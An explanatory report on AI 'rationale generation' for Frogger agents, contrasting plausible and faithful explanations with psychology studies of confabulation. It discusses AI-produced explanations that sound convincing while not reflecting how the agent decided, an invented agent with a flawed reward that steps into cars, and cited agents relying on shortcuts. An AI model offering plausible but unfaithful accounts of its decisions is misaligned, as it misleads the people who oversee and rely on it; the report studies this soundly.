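# Human-Style Rationales for AI Decisions: User Satisfaction and Causal Accuracy

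## What a rationale is and how it can be judged

A human-style rationale is a short explanation of something a computer system has done, in the words a person might have used after doing the same thing. The idea belongs to explainable AI, research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to their users. The best-documented examples of such rationales come from a group based mostly at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Between 2017 and 2019 the group built systems that explain moves in Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a road full of cars and then jump from log to log across a river.

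Suppose the frog steps to the right. *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) includes an explanation that its system produced for such a step: there were cars to the left and in front, "so I needed to move to the right to avoid them". A list of numbers, one for each action the frog could have taken, could also explain the step. An invented example is up 1.2, down 3.5, left 0.8, stay 2.9, right 6.1.

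The program that chooses the moves is the *agent*. The *state* is its situation at a given moment, here the positions of the frog, the cars and the logs, and the agent's *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. The kind of agent in the 2019 paper learns from rewards, by trial and error. It learns a *Q-value* for each action in each state, which is an estimate of the total future reward from taking that action there. Its policy is then to take the action with the highest Q-value, which in the list above is the step to the right.

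Most people would probably prefer the sentence about the cars. When Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, asked people to rank three robots by how satisfying their remarks were, the robot that recited bare numbers was ranked last most often. Yet the list of numbers is the explanation that shows how the agent decided, since the agent compared five numbers and took the largest. The list shows little else. A fuller account, as Ehsan and colleagues point out, would have to include the many sequences of moves the agent had explored and the equation it used to update its estimates, and would help only readers who already knew how such agents learn. For everyone else the agent is a *black box*, a system whose outputs they can see but whose workings they cannot follow.

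The sentence about the cars may also be true. Cars are part of the state, and an agent that loses reward when a car hits the frog should learn to assign low values to moves that put the frog under a car. But a separate model generated the sentence without using the Q-values. It had learned from recordings of human players which words go with which moves.

### From "rationalization" to "rationale generation"

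The group acknowledged from the start that rationalizations "need not accurately reflect the true decision-making process". Its 2017 paper defines AI rationalization as producing an explanation of an agent's behaviour "as if a human had performed the behavior". The paper contrasts this with explanation in the strict sense, which it takes to imply an accurate account of how the decision was made. The group hoped that rationalizations would be accessible to people without technical training, increase rapport and confidence between people and machines, and be quick enough to generate in real time because they don't have to be exact. The paper adds that other techniques may have to supplement rationalization when someone needs a deeper or more accurate account.

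Two years later, Ehsan and colleagues dropped the word "rationalization" because it can suggest making excuses for an action, often a controversial one. They also wanted a name that places agency with the person who receives and interprets the explanation rather than the machine that produces it. They renamed the technique *rationale generation* and called the model that produces the explanations the *rationale generator*. By a *rationale* they meant an explanation that justifies what the agent did with the kind of reasoning a person would use.

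In 2017, a rationalization had to give some insight into *what* the agent is doing. The 2019 definition uses the term "rationale" and makes a stronger claim, that rationales give insight into *why* the agent made a decision. Both definitions include the disclaimer that these explanations do not necessarily reveal the true decision process. The stronger claim is harder to check. Anyone can look at the screen to see whether there are cars on the left, but that is not enough to establish what caused the agent's decision.

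### The human precedent

The 2017 and 2019 papers justify such explanations on the grounds that people accept them from one another all the time. According to both, humans do not always have full conscious access to the reasons for their behaviour. When pressed, they may make up something plausible on the spot, which listeners still take as some insight into the speaker's mind. The 2017 paper cites no source for this, and the 2019 paper refers to the philosophers Ned Block and Jerry Fodor. The experimental support comes from psychology. Before the experimenters could say that a stated reason had missed the real cause of a choice, they had to know what that cause was, and people who test AI explanations later faced the same problem.

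In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) established what influenced people's answers by controlling the cause or by making the alternatives identical. In one study, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best in quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. No one mentioned position on the table when giving reasons, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked about it directly. In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean-moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answer (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide is the best-known detergent,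 or that their mother used it.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people answer such questions by reporting what seems a plausible cause of a choice like theirs, rather than by consulting a memory of the mental process. The best evidence they describe is an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows. Women read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters had varied five facts, such as her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They then judged her and said how each fact had influenced them. Other people, who had seen no file, guessed how such facts would influence a judgment. The two sets of answers were very similar, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. For judgments of the applicant's intelligence, where people generally know what ought to count, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects and the outsiders' guesses 0.98. For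 how much the readers liked her, their reports correlated −0.31 with the true effects.

A plausible explanation tends to be accurate when the real causes are the ones people expect. A reader who assumes the expected cause of a frog's sidestep will be right if the agent weighs the board as people do, but nothing in a Q-learning agent's training ensures that it does.

The stocking study compares groups, so it cannot show which shoppers were wrong. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a method that can identify individual errors. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had *not* chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap immediately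 in 46 of 354 such trials (13%), and in no more than 26% when later reports are included. Some of the reasons could only refer to the wrong face, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman praised the other woman's dark hair. Others could only refer to the face originally chosen, so the explanations sometimes reflected the real preference.

Raters scored the spoken reasons for certainty, detail and emotional engagement without knowing which came from the switched trials. They found no difference between the reasons people gave for choices they had made and the reasons they gave for choices they had not. Of the results, this is the most awkward for anyone who wants to judge explanations by how they sound.

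The most famous case is a single patient studied by the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga. Surgeons treating severe epilepsy had cut the bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* recounts that the left half, which controls speech and the right hand, saw a chicken claw, while the right half, which controls the left hand, saw a snow scene. Each hand then picked a matching card, the right hand a chicken and the left hand a shovel. The speaking half had no information about the snow. When asked about the shovel, the patient said, according to *Creative brains*, that one needs a shovel to clean the chicken coop, though he could have said that he did not know. Gazzaniga later proposed that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that makes sense of whatever it is given. Later work suggests that the two halves are less isolated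 than once thought. *Visual integration across fixation* notes that such patients can report in words that something appeared, and where, anywhere in their visual field. But detecting a stimulus requires much less information than recognising a snow scene, and the shovel story does not seem to depend on the halves being completely isolated.

These findings generalise less far than the papers' titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that people may often have been right to name some other factor as more important. The low detection rate in the face experiment may understate what people register, since *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (December 2025) reports evidence from pupil measurements and behaviour that participants covertly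 detect the switch. People can also describe their ordinary choices between options with several attributes rather well. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) compared the weight that people said they had given to each attribute with the weight that best fitted their actual choices. The average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies, and between a third and a half of participants gave an entirely correct description of how they chose, two to three times the proportion expected by chance.

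*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a philosophical objection too. It argues that sceptics have misread the stocking case, because introspection targets the decision process and they fault it for missing the psychological causes of that process. This may well be a good defence of introspection, but the shoppers' answers still don't explain why they chose the pair on the right, and someone who asks "why?" usually wants a cause. The precedent holds only in the weak form stated in the Frogger paper, that there are *times* when people lack access to their reasons and fill the gap. That shows such explanations are normal and acceptable in conversation, but gives no reason to think they are accurate. People also have at least some access to their own decisions, whereas a separate rationale generator has no such access to the decisions it explains.

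### Plausibility, satisfaction and faithfulness

The shopper's answer and the list of Q-values each have a strength the other lacks, and research on language-processing systems has terms for these strengths. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for conflating different criteria for a good explanation and called on them to state which one they were evaluating. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Faithfulness*, or "causal accuracy", is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process or, in causal terms, how accurately it reports what caused the decision. Plausibility is also called "persuasiveness", and faithfulness is also called "fidelity" or "transparency", but many papers name neither criterion.

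We also need the term *satisfaction* to describe the Frogger studies. It means how well people say an explanation meets their wish to understand, as expressed in ratings or rankings. Satisfaction usually rises with plausibility, but a listener can find an explanation believable and still want more. For example, "I will move right" is a believable announcement of a step to the right, but it doesn't explain the reason for the step.

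Jacovi and Goldberg describe a component that is added to a model and trained on human-written explanations to produce text explaining the model's decisions. Its explanations can be plausible, but they aren't guaranteed to be faithful. The training rewards the component for sounding like the human examples, not for matching the model's own process, so a fluent explanation may be right or wrong about the model. This description fits a Frogger rationale generator exactly. An unfaithful explanation matters little in a game, but Jacovi and Goldberg also give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the explanation beside it for the program's actual reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting.

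A rationale can also be faithful but unconvincing, as in the stockings example. "You preferred that pair partly because it was on the right" is faithful, as far as anyone can tell, but the people it described would not believe it. A program's real reasons can look just as odd to the person reading them.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so a critic can always find an input on which it departs from the model. They propose judging faithfulness by degree. An explanation method might be faithful enough for some tasks or kinds of input but not others.

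### What each kind of test measures

Three kinds of evidence bear on these criteria. The first is *ratings*, in which people say what they think of an explanation. Ratings measure plausibility or satisfaction, depending on the question. They cannot measure faithfulness because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The face experiment also supports this, since raters could not distinguish the reasons given for real choices from those given for switched ones.

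*Performance tests* measure whether an explanation helps people do something better, such as deciding when to trust a program's answer. A good result doesn't show that the explanation is true of the model, any more than a high rating does. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that explains its verdict on a text by highlighting the words that supposedly mattered. It highlights random meaningful words when the verdict is correct and random punctuation marks when the verdict is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the silly ones. Their decisions improve because the explanations look more convincing when the system is right, even though every highlight is false as a claim about what the system relied on.

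*Forward simulation* is a performance test more closely tied to the model's behavior. A person sees an input and the explanation and has to say what the model decided. A related concept, *simulatability*, is how well an observer with the explanation can predict what the system will do on other inputs. Using other inputs is important because a rationale that mentions moving right reveals the move it explains.

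*Intervention tests* change a possible cause of the decision and check whether the decision and the explanation change with it. This is the kind of test that bears directly on faithfulness, and Nisbett and Wilson's word-pair study is an example. A common version for programs that read text is erasure, where deleting the words that the explanation calls most important should change the decision, while deleting the least important ones should not. In Frogger, one could remove the cars to the left and in front of the frog and run the agent again. If the frog still steps to the right, those cars were not needed to produce the move, even if the rationale cited them.

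Part of an input can matter to a decision even if removing it changes nothing. Erasure tests assume that the parts of an input contribute independently, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing. But two cars may each be enough to make the agent avoid a square, in which case removing either one doesn't change what the agent does, although both mattered. An intervention test therefore measures whether a decision depends on what the experimenter changed while everything else was held in place, and judging a whole explanation takes many such changes.

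## How a system learns to explain moves from players' speech

A rationale generator needs recordings of people explaining their moves. Before they turned to Frogger, researchers at Georgia Tech had collected players' explanations for a project on the game Mario Bros. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes that project as a system with two models. One learns from rewards which actions to take. The other learns from human players' explanations to map the agent's state to a verbal explanation. Lipton adds that such explanations may not describe the agent's decisions faithfully, "however plausible they appear".

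The paper Lipton cites, *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL* (Krening, Harrison and colleagues, 2017), describes a different system. That system used people's explanations to teach an agent to play through reinforcement learning (RL), which is learning from rewards. No part of it generates an explanation, so Lipton's description is wrong. He refers to a "line of work", but the same group's earlier paper, *Object-Focused Advice in Reinforcement Learning*, was also about agents learning from human instruction. His account does fit the Frogger systems, which two of the same researchers, Brent Harrison and Mark Riedl, helped to build soon afterwards.

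In the Mario study, five participants each explained the game three times. They first spoke freely, then answered a prompt to name one action for each object, and finally filled in a form that listed the objects and actions. A sentiment-analysis program, which classifies text as positive or negative, sorted the spoken sentences into advice and warnings. It often misclassified advice as a warning when the sentence mentioned something unpleasant, such as a hole. Its accuracy on the free explanations was 56%, and rose to 83% when the researchers had it classify the clauses of negative sentences separately.

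The agent tried each piece of advice a fixed number of times in each situation before it relied on its own experience. After 400 rounds of training, an agent with the best advice fell into chasms about 16% of the time, compared with 34% for an agent without advice. But the advice in this test came from the forms. Krening and colleagues did not train an agent directly on what people had said aloud, so the paper's title slightly overstates what the experiment did.

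Many participants also gave reasons, which the system could not use. For example, "Jump on an enemy so you do not lose a life" contains advice followed by a rationale. The Frogger project needed a supply of such rationales.

### A grammar built from 225 remarks

In 2017, Ehsan and colleagues treated explanation as a translation problem. A translation program learns from parallel texts, such as the same speeches in French and English. Here one text would be a record of the game's states and actions, and the other would be what players said about them.

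To get the second text, the researchers had 12 people from three continents record themselves playing Frogger while thinking aloud. The players uploaded their videos to a transcription service and then matched their remarks to particular moves. This gave 225 action-rationale pairs, about 19 per player.

The group used the players' remarks to write a *grammar*, a set of rules that generates sentences resembling the players' own, rather than train its network directly on these pairs. It did so partly because a step to the right can have many good explanations, and a program that scored each output against a single player's remark would mark most of them wrong. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl, 2017) describes a grammar of this kind in which each rule can produce many different sentences. The researchers know which rule produced each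 sentence, so they can use that rule as the correct answer whatever the wording.

The grammar selects a rule based on a triple, (*s*₁, *a*, *s*₂), where *s*₁ is the state before the move, *a* is the move, and *s*₂ is the state after it. Each state consists of the frog's coordinates and the layout of the grid. An invented rule might apply when *s*₁ has a car directly to the left of the frog, *a* is a step to the right, and the frog is still alive in *s*₂. It could then generate "I moved right to dodge the car", "There was a car on my left so I went right", and other variants.

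Ehsan and colleagues made three maps, with obstacles on 25%, 50% or 75% of the squares. Cars filled the lower part of each map and logs the upper part. They had the grammar generate a rationale for every possible triple, grouped the results by rule, and set aside 20% of each group for testing. They then duplicated the remaining examples until every rule had 1,000, so that rules for rare situations counted as much in training as rules for common ones. Finally, they overwrote a random 30% of the map rows in both states of each training example with a dummy value, to stop the network from memorising particular boards. Because they did this after duplicating the examples, two copies of one triple could have different rows missing.

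### Encoder, decoder and attention

The network that learns the translation has two parts, an *encoder* and a *decoder*. Both are recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry information from each item to the next.

The encoder takes the game record as a sequence of symbols, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. After each symbol it computes a new list of numbers, *h*ᵢ, from that symbol and the previous list. The last list is a fixed-length summary of the entire sequence, which Ehsan and colleagues call the context vector.

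The decoder starts from this summary and produces the sentence word by word. At each step it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on the input *X* and on the words already produced. The probability of a whole sentence *Y*, made of the words *y*₁ to *y*ₘ, is the product of these steps:

P(*Y* | *X*) = P(*y*₁ | *X*) × P(*y*₂ | *y*₁, *X*) × … × P(*y*ₘ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ₋₁, *X*)

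Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together, only to raise this probability for the sentences in the training data. If the training sentence for a board is "I moved right to dodge the car", training makes those words more probable for that board.

A single summary is a tight bottleneck for an entire game board. *Attention* gets around it by letting the decoder draw on all the encoder's intermediate lists. For each word it computes a weighted average of them:

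*c*ₜ = *α*ₜ₁*h*₁ + *α*ₜ₂*h*₂ + … + *α*ₜₙ*h*ₙ

The weights *α* add up to 1, and the network learns to make them larger for the parts of the input that matter most to the next word. When that word is "left" or "right", for instance, most of the weight might fall on the squares beside the frog. The rationale generator uses these weights to choose its words, and they have no connection with the agent's choice of move.

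The 2017 network had two layers of *long short-term memory* (LSTM) units, a type of recurrent unit with gates that control what it keeps and discards. The hidden layers had 300 units, and training ran through the data 50 times.

### What the accuracy figures measure

The network can produce sentences that the grammar would never generate word for word, so the researchers had to work out which rule each output corresponded to before they could score it. They compared each output with every sentence the grammar can generate, using *BLEU*, a measure from machine translation. BLEU runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how many of the words and short word sequences in one text also occur in another, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. The researchers assigned each output the rule behind the most similar sentence and counted it as a match if the test example had the same rule.

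If several rules tied for the highest similarity, only one of them had to be correct. The researchers discarded outputs whose best BLEU score was below 0.7, so that garbled sentences could not match a rule by accident. They do not make clear whether a discarded output counted as an error or was left out of the calculation. If it was left out, the results would cover only the outputs that closely resembled something in the grammar.

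One baseline picked a random sentence from the grammar, and the other always used the most common rule on the map.

| Map | Network | Most common rule | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% obstacles | 0.777 | 0.168 | 0.00 |
| 50% obstacles | 0.687 | 0.204 | 0.00 |
| 75% obstacles | 0.80 | 0.178 | 0.00 |

The network beat both baselines on every map by statistically significant margins. It still missed the expected rule nearly a third of the time on the 50% map. The scores do not show how many of those misses were harmless, such as a true remark about a different car, and how many described things that were not on the board.

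Ehsan and colleagues conclude that their method can "accurately produce rationalizations that are appropriate to a given situation". Here, "accurately" means that the network produced the kind of sentence that the researchers' grammar prescribes for that board and move. They describe the network's role as learning "to reproduce the grammar". The test did not measure whether the sentences agreed with the agent. The grammar's rules do not refer to Q-values, and the test did not require an agent at all, because the examples covered every possible triple, including moves that no sensible player would make. The scores would therefore have been the same for an agent that moved at random.

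The network does learn something real about the game, though, and a companion experiment shows what. Harrison and colleagues trained the same kind of network on Frogger in the opposite direction. It received a sentence from a grammar and had to reconstruct the move and the 3 by 3 block of squares around the frog. They then used it to advise new agents on unfamiliar maps. For each action, an agent multiplied two probabilities, one from its own Q-values and one from the network, and rescaled the products to add up to 1:

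Pr(*a*) ∝ Pr_Q(*a*) × Pr_language(*a*)

To get the second probability, the system searched the training sentences for the one that best fitted the current board together with some action. It then computed the probability the network assigned to each action given that sentence. The advice had the most influence early in training, and the agent relied more on its own experience later.

Agents with this advice learned faster than agents without it. They also did better than agents that had the same example moves but no sentences, so the sentences themselves helped. The advantage persisted when 40% of the training sentences came from a randomly chosen rule instead of the correct one. The grammar's sentences therefore carry usable information about boards and good moves, and that information is the same whoever is playing.

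### Recording an explanation after every move

Writing the grammar took a lot of work, and a new game would have needed a new grammar. *Learning to Generate Natural Language Rationales for Game Playing Agents* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2018) replaced the grammar with a way of collecting enough real speech to train on directly. The 2019 paper uses the same method and reports the same data.

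The researchers built a version of Frogger that pauses for 10 seconds after every move. During the pause, the microphone switches on, the player explains the move, and speech-to-text software transcribes the explanation. Players can take more or less time and can correct the transcript on the spot. A trial with 14 players had shown that people often repeat a move for the same reason, so a "redo" button lets them reuse the previous explanation. After the game, players watch a replay of each move and edit the explanations again.

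Pausing after a move makes it clear which move the player is explaining, whereas the 2017 players had to match their words to moves afterwards from a video. The group calls the recordings think-aloud data, but a player who speaks during the pause is giving a reason after the fact, if only by a few seconds. Participants in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study were asked for their reasons at about the same point after choosing.

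Sixty people recruited online spent about 36 minutes each on the task and produced over 2,000 samples, roughly 33 per person. The researchers fed the players' edited transcripts into the network without further cleaning.

The network had the same encoder-decoder design with attention, but used *gated recurrent units* (GRUs) instead of LSTMs. A GRU is simpler and has fewer values to learn, and Ehsan and colleagues chose it because they had little data. Each hidden layer had 256 units, and training ran through the data 100 times. The decoder's vocabulary was 1,104 words.

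The group lost its automatic test when it stopped using the grammar, because real speech has no rule that identifies the right answer. The later papers report no equivalent of the 2017 accuracy scores and use people's ratings instead.

The method suits games with separate moves and natural places to stop. The group had not worked out how to collect explanations in a continuous task without intruding on the player, and did not know how much data a larger game would need. But the generator will work with any agent, however it was trained, as long as the system can write out its states and actions as a sequence of symbols.

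### Two views of the board

The later system comes in two versions, which differ in how much of the board the rationale generator receives. In the *focused view*, it receives only a 7-by-7 window of squares around the frog. The group had found that a Q-learning agent can play well with a limited window, so it gave the generator the same window. The group expected this version to produce short explanations about the frog's immediate surroundings.

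The *complete view* contains the whole board, so the generator can mention things further away, such as a log that will arrive in a few moves. For this view, the researchers added noise by replacing each square with a dummy value with a probability of 20%. This was meant to help the network generalise instead of learning accidental patterns, and to give every part of the board an equal chance to influence the explanation. They expected this view to produce longer explanations with more planning.

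Ehsan and colleagues asked whether the generator should have the same information as the agent or more. More information might improve the explanations, but it also makes the generator's task harder. Their comparison cannot isolate the effect of more information, because the complete view differs from the focused view in both input size and noise, and either could cause a difference in the explanations.

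The published accounts differ on when the 7 by 7 window was added. Ehsan and Riedl (2020), in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, write that the 2017 generator already used it. The 2017 paper describes the input as the frog's coordinates and the layout of the grid, and does not mention a window. The 2017 description is probably more reliable, because the group wrote it closer to the experiment. If it is right, the 2017 generator received the whole board, and the window was added later. Ehsan and Riedl instead present the complete view as the new version, and say they expected it to use information that the agent was not considering.

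### One move, from board to sentence

The frog's step to the right shows how the parts work together. Ehsan and colleagues give the explanations both versions generated for this move, but not the board, so the following window is invented. F is the frog, C is a car and a dot is an empty square.

```
. . C . . . .
. C . . . C .
. . . C . . .
. . C F . . .
C . . . . C .
. . . . C . .
. . . . . . .
```

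There is a car directly in front of the frog and another directly to its left. The system first *serializes* the board, writing out its squares as one long sequence with a symbol for each kind of object. It writes this window row by row as a string of 49 symbols that begins with two dots, a C and four dots. It then adds the frog's position on the full board, the move (right) and the number of lives left. In 2018, Ehsan and colleagues gave the input length as 261 symbols. They did not distinguish between the two views, but a number that large presumably refers to the whole board.

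The encoder processes this sequence symbol by symbol, and the decoder begins the sentence. Suppose it has produced "I had cars to the" and must choose the next word. It might give "left" a probability of 0.7, "right" 0.1, and divide the rest among the other words. "Left" gets the highest probability because players whose boards had a C just before the F, and who then stepped right, tended to mention a car on the left. In the simplest procedure, the decoder adds the most probable word to the sentence and moves on to the next. The focused-view generator produced the explanation quoted at the start of the report, about cars to the left and in front, one word at a time in this way.

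For the same step, the complete-view generator produced a different explanation, that the frog had moved right "to be more centered", which would give it more time to react to a car from either side. The first explanation refers to a danger that is already there, and the second to one that may come later. The moves that people later rated came from human players, not an agent, and the researchers fed them to the generator.

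The other printed examples follow a similar pattern. For a step up, the focused version mentions a clear path, and the complete version mentions a truck that will not hit the frog. For a step left, the focused version says in 13 words that the frog wants to jump onto the next log, while the complete version takes 37 words to explain that the logs will not arrive in time and what the frog will do about it. Both explanations of the step right have 22 words, so the complete version is not always longer.

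The longer explanations also sometimes use "law" where "log" would make sense. In one, the frog plans to jump off "if the law goes to the right of the screen", and in another it has to make sure that "the laws are aligned". The speech-to-text software had almost certainly misheard "log". Players could have corrected the transcripts, but evidently some did not, and the network learned to repeat the error.

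## Why such a rationale cannot show how the agent decided

The Frogger generators receive the game state and the move, but not the agent's Q-values or any other record of how the agent chose. They learned their sentences from players' speech. Both facts limit what a rationale can show about the agent's reasons, however good the network is.

The papers' wording can obscure this. The network that Ehsan and colleagues describe in 2017 translates only the board and the move, in the format the program stores them in. They call these "internal state-action representations", which sounds like a description of how the agent works.

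### The independence argument

Write *s* for the state before the move, *a* for the move and *s*′ for the state after it. The generator *g* turns these three into a probability distribution over sentences, *g*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), and the rationale *R* is a sentence drawn from that distribution. Let *π* stand for the agent's policy together with the Q-values behind it. Then, for every sentence *r*:

P(*R* = *r* | *s*, *a*, *s*′, *π*) = P(*R* = *r* | *s*, *a*, *s*′)

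The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the probability of the sentence for someone who knows the move, both states and the policy, and the right side is the probability for someone who knows only the move and both states. They are equal because *g* has no other input through which the policy could affect the sentence. Statisticians call this *conditional independence* and write it *R* ⊥ *π* | (*s*, *a*, *s*′).

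The condition after the bar matters. The policy does influence the rationale, because it picks the move, and a frog that goes left gets a rationale for going left. But all of that influence passes through the move. Someone who hears the rationales without watching the game can learn from them what the frog did. For someone who has already watched the move, Bayes' rule, which tells us how evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis, gives:

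P(*π* | *s*, *a*, *s*′, *r*) = P(*π* | *s*, *a*, *s*′)

The rationale gives this observer no reason to change what they believed about the policy after seeing the move. They can still learn about the board or about people from it. An observer who overlooked a car may learn that it is there, and one who has never played Frogger may learn how players think. The argument therefore doesn't undermine the group's 2017 claim that a rationalization gives insight into *what* the agent is doing, but the later claim about *why* needs other support.

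The generator's independence from the agent is also the method's main practical advantage, because the same generator can be used with any agent. But if it works unchanged for every agent, its rationales cannot show what is peculiar to any one of them.

### Two agents and one sentence

The agents and numbers in this example are invented. Agent A gains points for crossing the road and loses points when a car hits the frog. Agent B has a flawed reward that gives it 1 point for every step up, even a step into a car. A collision or a completed crossing sends the frog back to the start, and play continues. The return itself carries no penalty.

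Suppose each agent values a point on the next move at 0.8 of a point now. If agent B steps up on every move, its total is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, or 5. Any other move earns nothing and delays those points by one move, so it is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4. Both values are the same wherever the cars are.

| State | Agent | Up | Down | Left | Right | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane above is clear | A | 4.6 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 | Up |
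| Lane above is clear | B | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | Up |
| Car directly above | A | −8.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.3 | Stay |
| Car directly above | B | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | Up |

When the lane is clear, both agents step up. For a step of this kind, the focused-view generator produced the rationale "The path in front of me was clear so it was safe" to move forward. Since *s*, *a* and *s*′ are the same for both agents, the distribution of rationales is also the same, and if the decoder always takes the most probable word, so is the sentence.

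The rationale describes the board correctly for both agents. It is also a roughly accurate account of agent A's decision, because a car in the lane would have cut the value of stepping up from 4.6 to −8.0. But the clear lane did not affect agent B's decision, so the rationale does not explain it.

A few moves later there is a car directly above the frog. Anyone who believed the sentence would expect both agents to wait. Agent A waits, but agent B steps under the car. An observer who checked the Q-values could have suspected this earlier, because even on the clear road agent B had the same value for stepping down as for staying put.

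Agents A and B can need different explanations even though they behave alike while the lane is clear. Jacovi and Goldberg set out the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If this is true, a method that interprets two such models differently must be unfaithful. But the assumption applies to models that agree on all inputs, and A and B agree only while the lane is clear. The generator receives one move at a time, so it cannot tell whether two agents agree briefly or in general. The assumption also has a corollary that counts against the rationale, which is that an interpretation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's own. Someone who followed the rule "step up only when the path is clear" would not make agent B's second move.

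Agents can also make the same choices for much longer than one move. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 neural networks to copy the same optimal policy in a game where a taxi has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. The networks differed only in their random starting points. A model checker, a program that works through every situation a system can reach, showed that 82 of them behaved identically throughout the task.

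They then ranked the ten features of the game state by how strongly a small change in each one affected a network's output. The rankings often differed. In some networks, fuel came second and the taxi's horizontal position third, while in others the order was reversed. The published differences are modest, and such rankings are only a rough guide to what a network relies on. The networks' behaviour on longer tasks is firmer evidence. Gross and colleagues took five networks that were certain to finish five jobs and required them to finish seven. Two never finished, one always did, and the other two had chances of about 18% and 94%. A generator of the Frogger type would have given all five networks the same distribution of rationales for each move of the original task.

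### When the generator has more of the board than the agent

Agents A and B might have the same inputs as the generator, but under the complete view the generator can have inputs that the agent lacks. Suppose a Q-learning agent receives only the 7 by 7 window, which extends three squares in each direction and is enough to play well, while the generator receives the whole board. A log five squares away cannot have influenced the agent's move, so we know without an experiment that a rationale citing that log is false as an account of the decision.

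Here the generator can also give different explanations when the agent's reasons are the same. If two boards match inside the window and differ outside it, the agent has the same Q-values on both and makes the same move, but the generator may cite an approaching log on one board and a gap between logs on the other.

Distant logs can still affect the Q-values during training. If logs usually arrive soon after the frog reaches the river, the agent may learn that waiting there leads to more reward. But it learns this pattern over many games, and the position of a particular log outside the window does not affect its decision.

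The studies do not show how often this mismatch would occur. The moves being explained were made by human players who could see the whole board, so a complete-view rationale about logs that will not arrive in time may have been close to what the player was thinking. The problem would arise if someone used the same generator to explain the moves of an agent that sees only a window of the board.

The focused view solves this problem by giving the generator the agent's window, but the rationale and the policy remain independent. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), which covers systems that answer questions about images, points out that an explainer can receive the same inputs as the model it explains, and even give the same parts of them similar weight, but process them quite differently. The paper therefore treats similar weighting as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. The Frogger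 papers report no comparison between the generator's weighting and an agent's.

### The case for human reasons as predictions

Ehsan and colleagues claim only that a rationale gives some insight. The best argument for this is that players and the agent face the same hazards in the game. Players learn to avoid cars, and so does an agent that loses reward whenever a car hits the frog. If both adjust their moves to the same cars, a player explaining a move will often mention something that the agent's move also depended on. An observer who believes the rationale will then usually predict the agent correctly.

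This is compatible with the independence argument, because a rationale can match how the agent decided without any connection between the two. But the match depends on the agent responding to the board as people do, and the rationale isn't evidence that it does, since agent B gets the same sentence.

Good play is better evidence of how the agent decides. An agent can't keep crossing a busy road safely without adjusting to the traffic, so a long record of safe crossings would rule out agent B. If an agent has such a record, human reasons are a sensible first guess at how it decides in states like those it trained on.

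They can be wrong even there, because an agent may track a hazard or a target through something that no player would mention. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested six types of neural-network agent on the table-tennis game Pong. The computer opponent in Pong moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle's position is a good guide to the ball's height. When the researchers kept that paddle still while the ball travelled towards the agent, five of the six types went from winning to losing heavily, one of them falling from an average score of 18 to −15. A player would explain the agent's moves by pointing to the ball, and in ordinary games that explanation would predict the moves well. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a Pong agent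 that outplays its opponent but cannot return the ball once the opponent is hidden.

An earlier study, *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), mapped the image regions that affected a strong Pong agent's output. As the ball approached, little affected the output except the agent's own paddle. The paper notes that this "cannot be determined by just observing behavior", and a rationale generator receives only a record of behaviour.

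The defence is weaker still in unfamiliar states. In Freeway, a game similar to Frogger, a chicken crosses a motorway. Blüml and colleagues tested two variations in which all the cars stand still. Their six agents normally scored between 27 and 34. All six fell to 11 or lower in at least one variation, although four scored above their normal level in the other. Human players' scores improved on 13 of the 15 modified games in the study, including Freeway. "I moved forward because no car was coming" would have been a reasonable rationale for many of the agents' moves in normal traffic, but a poor basis for predicting what they did when the cars stood still.

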